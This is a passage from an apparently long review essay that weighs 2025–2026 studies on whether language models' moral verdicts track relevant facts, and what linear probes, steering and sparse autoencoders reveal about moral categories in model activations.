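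Skórski and Landowska also prompted general-purpose models to do the task without training, and concluded that fine-tuning remains superior. They scored each model with F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of relevant posts that it flags. On tweets, the classifier trained on tweets averages 0.74 across the five foundations and Claude Sonnet 4 averages 0.53. The classifier trained on Reddit, which is the fairer comparison, averages 0.60. On Reddit posts, the classifier trained on Reddit averages 0.58, Claude 0.46 and the classifier trained on tweets 0.49. More than two thirds of the classifier's lead therefore depends on being trained and tested on the same collection. The labels also put the prompted models at a disadvantage, because a foundation counted as present if any annotator saw it, so a model that flags only clear cases will miss many labelled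 posts.

### Irrelevant stories and added feelings

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant material changes models' moral judgments. They collected 60 "moral distractors", half of them short stories and half photographs. Some were pleasant, such as a picnic, some neutral, such as getting ready for work, and some unpleasant, such as a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone from a duty. They then placed the distractors before moral questions, including choices between an action that follows a common moral rule and one that breaks it.

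An unpleasant story lowered the probability that the small model Llama-3.2-3B would choose the rule-following action by more than 30 percentage points on average. This happened even in scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered the probability. Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one lowered it by at most slightly more than 10 points in any of the four models. Most of the drop therefore comes from putting a long irrelevant text in front of a very small model. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no statistically significant shift in its judgments of everyday acts or Reddit dilemmas. Photographs moved the average by less than two points.

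Qwen3-4B's written reasoning suggests another explanation, which is that the model may have been predicting behaviour. When the prompt described an annoying roommate, the reasoning covered whether the user might be in a bad mood and what the user would then probably do. A model can correctly predict what an irritated person will do and still be able to identify what that person ought to do.

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reused the distractor stories and got a more favourable result. They asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, both alone and with a distractor story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat added. They converted the lists into vectors and measured their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Lists for the same case with and without the added material had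 an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The models often listed a different number of features when material was added, but the content mostly stayed the same. However, a model could list the same considerations both times and still weigh them differently when it reaches a verdict.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a feeling to first-person statements. For example, the narrator cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet while "feeling relief" or "feeling sadness". Seven models rated acceptability from 1 to 7. For 4,678 contested situations, positive feelings raised Qwen-3-8B's average rating by 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. The corresponding changes for GPT-5.1 were only +0.12 and −0.24.

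Saim and Jiang ran a stricter test on the justice part of ETHICS, which has groups of four nearly identical claims. For example, expecting your boyfriend to take you to dinner is reasonable because it's your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. They added the same feeling to all four claims in a group and counted a reversal if the two unreasonable claims then got a higher average rating than the two reasonable ones. Llama-3.1-8B reversed 20 per cent of groups under negative feelings, the highest rate in the study. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash reversed 3 or 4 per cent. With feelings added, the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims also narrowed in 18 to 58 per cent of groups, but random variation would narrow many gaps too.

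Whether the feelings are irrelevant is debatable. Remorse raised the models' ratings, and many people think better of someone who regrets what they did, even if regret doesn't make the act right. The reversals are harder to defend than the shifts, because a feeling that all four claims share gives little reason to rank a bad excuse above a good one.

### Wording, narrator and answer format

*The Fragility of Moral Judgment in Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) compares more kinds of irrelevant change than any of these studies. It uses 2,939 dilemmas that people posted in early 2025 on Reddit's best-known forum for moral verdicts. Four models decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

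| What changed | Verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Surface edit, such as a different time of day | 7.5 |
| Added cue, such as "everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8 |
| Point of view | 24.3 |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8 |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5 |
| Free-form advice in place of a fixed label | 55.0 |

The researchers judged that the effect of surface edits was within the models' ordinary variation, since three runs on the same text were not unanimous for 8.3 per cent of dilemmas. That baseline is a little too high, because a further run would differ from the majority of three only about half as often. Surface edits therefore probably have a small real effect.

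Retelling the dilemma in the third person changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts. A version that kept the first person but removed the forum's idiom still changed 21.3 per cent, so much of the point-of-view effect may come from the text no longer looking like a post on that forum. Verdicts moved from blaming one party towards blaming both or neither. We would expect this shift from a model that had learned how the forum's readers vote and then stopped predicting their votes, but the researchers also adapted their instructions to each format, which may have contributed.

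The figure of 55 per cent overstates the instability, because a second model had to sort the free-form advice into the five possible labels, and two people who did the same sorting agreed only 66 per cent of the time. Some of the change was real, since the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. When the models could answer freely, they mostly offered support and practical advice, which may reflect their training as assistants more than their judgement of the case.

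Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how to separate a judgment from the format of the answer. The dilemmas ask whether to harm someone or break a rule for a greater good. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses doing so when "yes" expresses endorsement ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability when "no" does ("Do you oppose?"). Then:

stance z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

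pull of the answer format b = p₊ − p₋

If p₊ = 0.3 and p₋ = 0.9, then z = 0.2 and b = −0.6. A model with these values slightly favours the harmful act but strongly favours the word "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an average b of −0.91, close to the limit of −1. The word accounted for −0.70 of this, and the order of the options accounted for the rest. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased on this measure. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model strongly favoured the affirmative verdict, whichever label expressed it.

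The same models were much steadier when they rated each course of action on a numerical scale. Estimates of their stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across differently worded scales, on a range from −1 to 1. The ratings also agreed well with decisions the models wrote in their own words (median correlation 0.87). *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar result for rewording. Two new wordings left a model's most common rating unchanged in only 50 to 75 per cent of dilemmas, but the ranking of the dilemmas hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.87. Forced choices, the source of many flip rates in this literature, therefore make models look less consistent than they are.

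### Changing the facts

Missed changes are the more serious error for the claim that models have learned a moral concept. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* tests for them most directly. The individual items show why models and people agreed less on its 30 reworded scenarios. The researchers changed a word or two so that the meaning changed, then had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered scenarios from −4 to 4. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* gives these average ratings, among others:

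| Original → altered scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Taking a shortcut → running on the course to win a marathon | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |

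Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings changed by 2.20 points, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42, Llama-3.1-70B's by 1.18, and Centaur's by 1.25. Centaur is a version of Llama-3.1-70B that other researchers had fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

Some altered scenarios, such as one about closing the elevator door on an elderly mosquito, are so strange that a model might have read them as misprints, although the instructions said that they contained no errors. That doesn't explain the marathon result. Running on the course in order to win is what marathon runners do, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it almost as low as the scale allows, seemingly because the sentence resembles a familiar one about cheating. This is strong evidence that GPT-4o-mini relied on surface cues or loose local similarities for such items. The evidence doesn't extend to current models,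 which the study didn't include. GPT-5.1's low reversal rate on the justice groups is some sign that newer models notice one-detail changes, but ETHICS has been online for years, so GPT-5.1 may have seen the items in training.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, both reworded and altered the scenarios they gave to nine recent models. In one of the three scenarios, a customer-service agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost. The researchers wrote five paraphrases and set five prices, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times.

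As the stakes rise, the rate at which a model acts should either stay the same or move in one direction. Apart from a correction for noise, the measure of this is the net change in the rate from the first level of stakes to the last, divided by the total movement along the way. Rates of 90, 70, 40, 20 and 10 per cent give 80/80 = 1, while rates of 90, 50, 70, 20 and 10 give 80/120, or about 0.67. The result was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an upgrade 96 per cent of the time at the lowest price and 2 per cent at the highest. The measure is lenient, though, because a model whose recommendations don't change with the price also scores 1, and those of Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large barely changed.

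Paraphrasing also had a large effect, moving the rate by up to 99 percentage points with the stakes held fixed. For eight of the nine models, it moved the rate by more than 50 points in at least one case. But a decisive model can have the largest maximum shift even when its policy barely changes. Suppose a model recommends any upgrade below £20 a month, and a paraphrase raises its limit to £25. At a price of £22, the rate jumps from 0 to 100 per cent.

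Libert and colleagues also added facts that settled each dilemma, such as permission from the manager or a request from the customer's own representative. In a scenario about a financial company's privacy policy, GPT-5.4 was erratic while the dilemma was open but chose correctly almost every time once the facts had settled it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfectly predictable in the open dilemma but chose correctly only about 71 per cent of the time once it was settled. It kept disclosing details after the legal team had reported errors in the documents. Even within a single scenario, a model can evidently be prone to false changes but not missed changes, or the reverse, so a test of consistency can't replace a test of sensitivity.

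Holism about reasons calls for a harder test, one that looks at what psychologists call interactions, where one fact changes the effect of another. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites a comparison across 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced the effects of single factors more reliably than interactions. Few of those experiments may have been about morality, but the result fits a learner that gives each feature a roughly fixed weight.

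#### Pressure in the right and wrong direction

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether models can tell a good correction from a bad one. They gave nine models 2,000 ETHICS items and 1,000 factual questions, each with two possible answers, then added a note saying that leading experts, or a large majority of people, had chosen one of them. When the strongest notes contradicted their answers, models changed 40.2 per cent of wrong factual answers and 31.8 per cent of right ones. For moral items the rates were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. Kim and Flanigan call this "directional blindness" and conclude that models follow social pressure more readily when it favours the right answer on factual questions, but not on moral ones.

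The conclusion doesn't follow, because the models' initial accuracy on the moral items averaged only 50.3 per cent, which is chance. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, the items it got "right" and the items it got "wrong" are two random samples of the same kind of item. The note contradicts the first answer in both samples, so we would expect the model to change its answers at the same rate in each, whether or not it can judge the advice. Even GPT-4o scored only 48.6 per cent, although it had done well on much of the Japanese version of ETHICS. The most likely explanation is that something went wrong when the researchers turned the items into A/B questions.

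The experiment shows that an endorsement without any reasons can change models' answers. The share of answers that changed ranged from about one in eight for GPT-4o to two in three for GPT-4o-mini. These changes aren't plainly errors, since someone who is unsure of a verdict has some reason to listen to experts.

### People are inconsistent too

One could reply to the evidence of false changes that people's moral judgments also shift with mood and framing, and nobody concludes that people lack moral concepts. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made shoppers more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made people less helpful. In others, people exposed to a disgusting smell expressed more disapproval of gay marriage. Critics have questioned some of this research, but few would claim that such influences never affect human judgment.

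Instability alone doesn't show that a model lacks a concept. A tired accountant can make mistakes in addition and still have the concept of a sum. Most false changes in the larger models likewise look like lapses in an ability that usually works.

But this reply is limited because the people in those experiments smelled something, whereas a model only reads a story about a smell. The right comparison is with people who read the same story, and such comparisons are scarce. Saim and Jiang had four people rate 100 of their situations and found no consistent effect of the added feelings. But one rater's average rose by 0.85 points with negative feelings and another's fell by 0.26, and four people are too few to show that humans are steadier than models. The comparison is clearer for yes/no wording, where Huang cites earlier research in which models' answers depended on the wording far more than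 people's did.

Nor does the reply explain the missed changes. People noticed the difference between releasing the guilty and releasing the innocent, and GPT-4o-mini did not.

If a model is inconsistent in the ways people are, that also fits the view that it has learned a pattern in human reactions. The distractor and emotion studies found some of this kind of inconsistency, mainly in small models. The effects of answer format fit that view less well, unless people show them to the same degree.

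### Borderline cases and stronger models

Unwarranted changes of verdict cluster in borderline cases. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, altering the text changed 54.0 per cent of verdicts that nobody was at fault and 50.6 per cent of verdicts that everyone was, but only 8.9 per cent of verdicts against the other party. A model was also more likely to change its verdict on an edited dilemma if its verdicts on that dilemma varied between runs, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49.

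Some verdicts change more often than others partly because they are rarer. More than half of all verdicts blamed the other party. If an edit made a model draw a new verdict at random from its usual mix, a verdict with a 55 per cent share would change 45 per cent of the time, and one with a 5 per cent share would change 95 per cent of the time. The correlation with variation between runs is therefore better evidence of clustering.

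We'd expect clustering from a learner that adds up considerations and compares the total with a threshold. If an irrelevant edit can shift the total by at most d, only cases within d of the threshold can flip. A learner that relied on a patchwork of local similarities should be least stable on unfamiliar cases, including ones that everyone agrees about. None of these studies distinguishes between the two kinds of learner, but a researcher could do so by independently varying how much people disagree about a case and how rarely similar cases appear in ordinary text.

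The missed changes don't cluster in the same way. The altered marathon and beard cases are unfamiliar, but they aren't moral dilemmas. They count in favour of the patchwork reading, at least for GPT-4o-mini.

Stronger models make fewer errors of some kinds. Added feelings and irrelevant stories changed the answers of large models less than those of most small ones, although the larger model in a family was sometimes more sensitive to stories. All ten models in Huang's tests still showed some bias from answer format, and neither size nor release date predicted how much. Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help either. Four reasoning models in the Reddit study still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the format changed. Paraphrases shifted the answers of every model that Libert and colleagues tested, mostly models from 2026, by 46 points or more at least once.

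The most important question for the dispute about descriptive structure is whether stronger models miss fewer relevant changes, and it is also the question with the least evidence. An updated version of the rewording study would need new scenarios, small factual changes that aren't bizarre, and ratings instead of forced choices. It should also include matched non-moral changes, such as a new word that turns a dangerous act into a safe one.

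## Reading moral categories from a model's activations

Much of the inconsistency in models' moral verdicts comes from the answer format. Researchers can avoid that problem by examining the activations a model computes while it processes a description of an act, instead of its answer. Several groups have found moral categories easy to read from activations. Li, Teng and Wang (2026) nevertheless conclude in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* that models are internally indifferent to morality. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers were trying to read different things.

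### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers build and compare probes in five steps.

1. They run the model on each text and record the activations at one layer. A layer produces a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word, so they either average these lists or keep only the last one.
2. They fit the probe. It multiplies each number in the list a by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·a + b)). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant until texts with one label get high probabilities and texts with the other get low ones. The model itself stays the same.
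3. They test the probe on texts that it did not see in training.
4. They treat the weights as a direction. If we picture each text as a point whose coordinates are its activations, the weights form an arrow along which the probability rises fastest. Dividing the weights by the arrow's length leaves only its direction.
5. They compare two directions by their *cosine*, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

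In a layer with only two numbers, a probe might have weights (2, −1) and a constant of −3. A text with activations (3, 1) gets a score of 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, which converts to a probability of about 0.88. A second probe with weights (1, 2) is perpendicular to the first, since 2×1 + (−1)×2 = 0, so moving a text's activations along one probe's direction doesn't change its score on the other.

Real layers have thousands of numbers. In a layer with 2,048 numbers, two random directions are almost perpendicular. Their cosine typically has a magnitude of around 0.02, so even a cosine of 0.2 is much larger than chance would typically produce. A probe with more weights than training texts can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, so only its accuracy on held-out texts is informative.

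Some researchers skip the training and find a direction by subtracting the average activations for one label from the average for the other. With either method, success shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. One way to test whether the model uses it is *steering*, which means adding the direction to the activations, or removing it, and checking whether the output changes.

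### Three different targets

"Moral probes" can have at least three targets, and a probe can succeed on one of them while missing the others.

| Target | Two texts that differ in this respect |
|---|---|
| Whether a text concerns morality | She kept the wallet she found. / She kept the seashell she found. |
| Which moral category it falls under | He mocked a stranger's stammer. / He sold his team's plans to a rival. |
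| Whether the act is right or wrong | She kept the wallet she found. / She returned the wallet she found. |

The sentences about keeping the wallet and returning it both concern morality, and both belong under fairness. A perfect probe for either of those properties would therefore give the two sentences the same score, so only a probe for right and wrong has to tell them apart.

### Early directions for morality and wellbeing

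In 2021 Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral dimension" in the language model BERT that corresponds roughly to what people think one should and shouldn't do. This was an early example of a *moral direction*, a line in activation space along which texts with different moral labels separate. Freire, Tan and Emmons note in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) that Schramowski's group found it with principal component analysis. This method finds, without using labels, the direction along which a set of activations varies most, called the first principal component.

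Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, applied the method to the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, which ranks pairs of situations, such as eating a sour apple and eating a sour laundry pod, by pleasantness. They used a GPT-3-based model from OpenAI that turns each text into 1,536 numbers. Using only the first principal component, they identified the more pleasant situation 73.9 per cent of the time, close to the 74.6 per cent achieved by a version of BERT fine-tuned on the labelled examples. With 300 components, accuracy rose to 81.8 per cent.

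For the one-component result, labels only determined which end of the line was pleasant and where to put the threshold. But the dataset also provided some guidance. Its situations were written to differ in pleasantness, so it is not very surprising that the activations varied most in that respect. Freire and colleagues count the choice of data as a form of supervision.

Pleasantness is a non-moral property that is hard to define, yet a single direction in a model's activations captures much of it. Finding a direction for a moral term would therefore not distinguish moral terms from other terms that are hard to define.

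### Six foundations in three small models

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of the six moral foundations, using activations from three Allen Institute for AI base models with between 1.5 and 7.3 billion weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 40 pairs of sentences for each foundation from hand-written examples. Each pair had a moral sentence and a neutral one matched for length, grammar and topic. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs and tested on the other eight.

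Every probe reached 100 per cent accuracy in at least one layer, but a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79 per cent. In the smallest model, the probes got at least 15 of the 16 sentences right at the first layer, where the network has barely begun to combine words, so vocabulary alone may have been enough to identify most of the moral sentences.

The angles between the six directions are more informative. Their cosines would be close to 1 if the model had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if the six categories had nothing in common. In a middle layer of the smallest model, the mean cosine was 0.26 and the cosine for every pair was positive. Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their mean cosine was 0.013.

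We can picture each moral direction as the sum of a part common to all six and a perpendicular part of its own. A cosine of 0.26 then means the common part makes up 26 per cent of the direction's squared length. So the categories share something, but most of each direction is specific to its category.

It is less clear what they share. Comparing any vivid text with bland text can produce a common direction. When six non-moral probes all used the same pool of neutral sentences, their mean cosine was 0.53. Giving each moral sentence its own neutral twin removes much of this effect, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it doesn't remove emotional tone. Moral sentences tend to be more emotionally charged than their twins. The sentiment probe is only one of the six, so it can't show whether emotional tone explains the common direction. A better control would use several kinds of emotional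 but non-moral text, such as accounts of storms, illnesses and lost matches, each with a calm twin.

The non-moral set is also a weak comparison because its concepts, such as tense and topic, are unrelated to each other, whereas care and fairness are both parts of morality. Six branches of medicine might share a direction too. The difference between 0.26 and 0.013 shows that moral categories are more alike than unrelated concepts are, but not that morality is more unified than other subjects.

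#### The grouping that the theory predicts

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into communities, will form another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this division. In the middle layer described above, the mean cosine was 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them.

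The significance test could not have confirmed the prediction at the usual threshold of 0.05. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the p-value would have been 0.10 even if the predicted division had fitted best. The actual p-values in the smallest model ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. A weak grouping might exist without this test detecting it.

Some of the similarities suggest that the directions reflect subject matter. The directions for liberty and authority have a cosine similarity of 0.32 in that layer and 0.39 in the last one, among the highest of any pair, although people often invoke one to argue against the other. Texts about either are likely to mention people in power.

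#### Other texts and other stages of training

As an independent check, Reblitz-Richardson computed new directions from 30 short vignettes that psychologists had written and validated. The cosine between the old and new directions for the same foundation was only 0.07 to 0.21. This is well above chance, but directions for *different* foundations within one collection, computed by the same method, had a mean cosine of about 0.4 or more. A typical care direction was therefore closer to the loyalty direction from its own collection than to the care direction from the other.

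Noise explains part of this, since each foundation had only five vignettes. Comparing every foundation with the same neutral texts also inflates the similarity within a collection. Still, the source of the texts seems to have affected these directions at least as much as the foundation each direction was supposed to represent.

The directions come from training on text. At the start of the smallest model's training, the probes performed at chance and the mean cosine was 0.06. After 5,000 steps, the probes were 97 per cent accurate and the mean cosine was 0.34. The cosine then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, so the categories became slightly more distinct.

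Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. At its best layer, about 12 per cent of each dilemma direction lay in the plane of its own two foundation directions, compared with 4 per cent for pairs of unrelated foundations. Each dilemma's two foundations contributed almost equally. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as the model representing the conflict and not a judgment that resolves it. The design can't support this interpretation, because the probes only had to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, and that task wouldn't reveal a judgment even if the model had formed one.

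### Fourteen models and a stricter baseline

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared moral violations with breaches of social convention, which is a more demanding test than comparing them with neutral sentences. The researchers started with psychologists' vignettes and used GPT-5-mini to expand the set to about 200 per category. Each vignette is a single sentence about something an onlooker sees, such as a teenager laughing at someone struggling with their groceries. For each of five moral foundations (they left out liberty), the researchers averaged the activations for its violations and subtracted the average for the breaches of convention. They did this in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with 7 to 70 billion weights.

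Both sides of this contrast describe behaviour that breaks some norm, so a direction that represented only norm-breaking should largely cancel out. Yu and colleagues also checked the vignettes with software that scores emotional tone, and found no negative tone common to the five foundations. This check is weak, because the software gave the care vignettes, which describe cruelty, an almost neutral average of −0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

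The main test used Reddit posts that annotators had sorted by moral foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts that expressed the foundation scored higher than non-moral posts at the best layer, but the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. For authority, the easiest foundation to detect, a random labelled post outscored a random non-moral one 61 per cent of the time in the median base model. The figure for loyalty was 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The DeBERTa classifier that Skórski and Landowska trained on thousands of labelled tweets reached 75 to 82 per cent on Reddit comments.

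These modest figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose each best layer using the same posts they tested it on. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored *lower* than non-moral ones along the direction in about a third of layers. Instruction tuning reduced this share to 4 per cent, but in other models it weakened the separation between moral and non-moral posts. The categories were already present in the base models.

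Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several irreducible dimensions, against the view that moral judgment reduces to perceived harm. But subtracting averages will produce five directions for any five labels, and some of these five were barely distinct. The directions for loyalty and authority were almost the same in all 14 models. In 12 of them, fairness was closer to authority than to care, which again doesn't fit the grouping the theory predicts. Even clearly separate directions would not refute a harm-based view, because assault and betrayal can both be wrong for the harm they cause and still be different topics.

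#### What the directions contain

The researchers broke the directions down further with *sparse autoencoders*. These are separate networks that rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary. GPT-5.1 described the texts that activated each feature most strongly, and people checked the descriptions.

In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the features closest to the care direction included one for graphic physical suffering and another for collective trauma. Many other features responded to subject matter, with no obvious moral judgment. One near the authority direction responded to job titles like "assistant professor", and another to official guidance on food safety. A feature near the fairness direction responded to discussions of how strong the evidence in medical studies is. Such features help identify what a text is about, but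 they can't separate just acts from unjust ones.

#### Steering with the foundation directions

Yu and colleagues then added each foundation's direction to the activations at one layer and recorded how the model rated statements on a moral questionnaire from 1 to 5. They varied the amount added from minus one fifth to plus one fifth of the layer's typical activation size. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating for the foundation rose almost linearly with that amount. General knowledge scores fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

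The size of the effect varied widely. The researchers report a slope of 1.42 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.28 rating points at full strength, and a slope of 0.13 for the base version of Mistral-7B, or less than 0.03 points. For each combination, they picked the layer with the steepest rise among those with a good straight-line fit, so the 68 successes partly reflect that choice. They report no comparison with random directions of the same size, so we can't tell how much an arbitrary change of that size would have moved the ratings.

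A further experiment is more persuasive, because steering the models along a direction from authority towards care also changed their answers to a different questionnaire, about general values like tradition and benevolence. The change had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases, although some of these outcomes overlap. The change in political self-description had the predicted sign in only 4 of 14 models.

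These directions therefore probably affect what models endorse. However, making a model rate care as more important is different from making it better at telling kind acts from cruel ones.

### The evidence for "moral indifference"

Li and colleagues looked for the distinction between right and wrong directly. They used Social Chemistry, the crowdsourced collection that supplied most of Delphi's training data, and kept 251,514 judgments that each came from a single annotator. Annotators had rated each action from −2 (very immoral) to 2 (very moral) and estimated on a scale from 0 to 4 how many people would agree. The researchers combined these into a score:

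score = (size of rating / 2) × (agreement / 4)

Each action has ten scores, one for the virtuous side and one for the vicious side of each of five foundations. For example, an entry that describes doing something that makes others lose trust in you has a rating of −1 and an agreement of 3, so its score for betrayal is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

For the main analysis, Li and colleagues ran a balanced subset of 16,315 actions through 23 open models ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights. Each prompt was an action followed by the words "is morally".

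- **Virtue and vice were close together.** The researchers averaged the activations for the highest-scoring actions on each side of a foundation and compared the two averages. In most models they did not separate reliably, and in middle layers their cosine often exceeded 0.5. The gpt-oss-120b models were the exception, with overall averages from −0.38 to −0.03.
- **Models tracked degrees of virtue and vice only loosely.** Actions with higher scores should lie closer to the average of the highest-scoring ones. The rank correlation between closeness and score stayed below 0.55 in every model.
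- **Probes predicted the scores poorly.** The best adjusted R², a measure of the share of variation in human scores that a probe accounts for, was 0.26.

Neither larger models nor models with safety training did better. Li and colleagues conclude that alignment changes how models behave but does not remove this indifference.

They also tried to repair the indifference in Qwen3-8B. They retrained the moral features of a sparse autoencoder to match the human scores and fed its output back into the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the altered and unaltered models' responses to 1,000 adversarial prompts and chose the altered model's up to 75.4 per cent of the time. Because there was no other comparison, the gain might come from feeding back the output of any autoencoder trained on descriptions of everyday behaviour. The result also doesn't establish that indifference caused the unaltered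 model's weaker responses.

### Why the results differ

Most of the apparent conflict comes from which texts the researchers compared. Comforting a child and mocking a child are opposites morally, but they have almost everything else in common. Imagine activations with just two numbers, one for subject matter and one for the verdict. Kind acts are at (3, 1), cruel acts at (3, −1) and neutral texts at (0, 0). The cosine between kind and cruel acts is

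(3×3 + 1×(−1)) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8

By Li and colleagues' first measure, this model would count as indifferent. A probe that read only the second number would still separate kind acts from cruel ones perfectly, and a probe that read only the first would separate both from neutral texts. All three results can therefore hold in one model. A model can represent the verdict even when the cosine between virtue and vice is high, because a high cosine shows only that the verdict takes up less of the activations than the subject does.

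Li and colleagues subtracted the average activation across all the actions before making their comparison. This removes what all the actions share, but not what the actions within one foundation share. Their second measure, closeness to the average, has a similar weakness because it gives weight to every dimension, including those unrelated to morality. A trained probe can learn to ignore such dimensions.

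The results also depend on how the examples were labeled. Reblitz-Richardson and Yu et al. mostly built their directions from generated sentences meant as clear examples of a category. Li et al. used one annotator's opinion of each action because averaging would smooth over differences between people. But one person's opinion includes quirks and mistakes. If two annotators' scores correlated at 0.5, even a model that had learned the average opinion perfectly could correlate with one annotator's scores at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71. With a ceiling like that, a correlation of 0.55 would be weaker evidence of indifference.

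The probe results come closest to a fair test, since these probes learned from the human scores. Here the difficulty is the adjustment for the width of the model:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1)/(n − d − 1)

where n is the number of test actions and d is the number of activations per text. Statisticians use this correction when they evaluate a model on the data they fitted it to. On held-out data it penalises wide models twice, because overfitting has already lowered their scores. The best result came from a version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 activations per text. If the test set included all 16,315 actions, the unadjusted R² would be about 0.45, and with fewer test actions it would be higher still.

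Li and colleagues also report R² values as low as −50,000 in the final layers of gpt-oss-120b, and suggest that the model may discard its moral information there. A probe that ignored the activations and always predicted the average score would get an R² of about zero, so −50,000 more likely means the fitting failed.

Models' behaviour also suggests that their activations encode the difference between right and wrong. Mistral-7B, which is similar in size to many models in the study, matched nearly all the commonsense verdicts in ETHICS without human labels. A network can't produce such verdicts unless its activations encode that difference somewhere.

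Part of Li and colleagues' conclusion still holds despite these objections. The verdict does not seem to be the main thing organising activations, even when the prompt ends with "is morally", and neither do the foundations. When Li and colleagues had an algorithm group the actions without labels, the groups matched the five foundations at less than 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reblitz-Richardson found a match of only 0.03 on a similar measure. Li and colleagues' groups matched virtue, vice and neutrality better, at up to about 0.5, but mostly in layers where the algorithm had set aside a large share of the actions as noise.

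### Which target bears on descriptive structure

A particularist can accept that models detect moral subject matter. Right and wrong acts both concern morality, so a feature common to all moral texts can't distinguish wrong acts from right ones. Categories such as care and loyalty show in more detail how a model divides up the subject, but they are as consistent with many local similarities among wrong acts as with a single pattern shared by all of them. Even if "wrong" covered an unrelated assortment of cruelties, betrayals and frauds, we would still expect the model's activations to contain a separate direction for each kind of act.

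The most important distinction to test is between right and wrong, and researchers can test it only with texts that share a subject and differ in verdict. But even a very accurate probe for wrongness would not settle the main question of whether wrong acts share a single underlying property, because a probe reads the result of everything the earlier layers have computed. Those layers might detect cruelty in one way and fraud in another, then record both results in the same place. A model could therefore have a single direction for wrongness even if wrongness is a disjunctive property, such as being either cruel or fraudulent.

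As with verdicts, the evidence would be stronger if a probe succeeded on a kind of wrong act left out of its training. Even then, the network might check for each kind of wrong separately and only combine the results in later layers. A probe fitted to a late layer might still succeed on the omitted kind, so it would help to know how early in the network the transfer appears. Reblitz-Richardson, Yu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues did not run this test, though other researchers have begun to try probes for one part of ETHICS on the other parts.

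## Whether moral directions transfer and whether models use them

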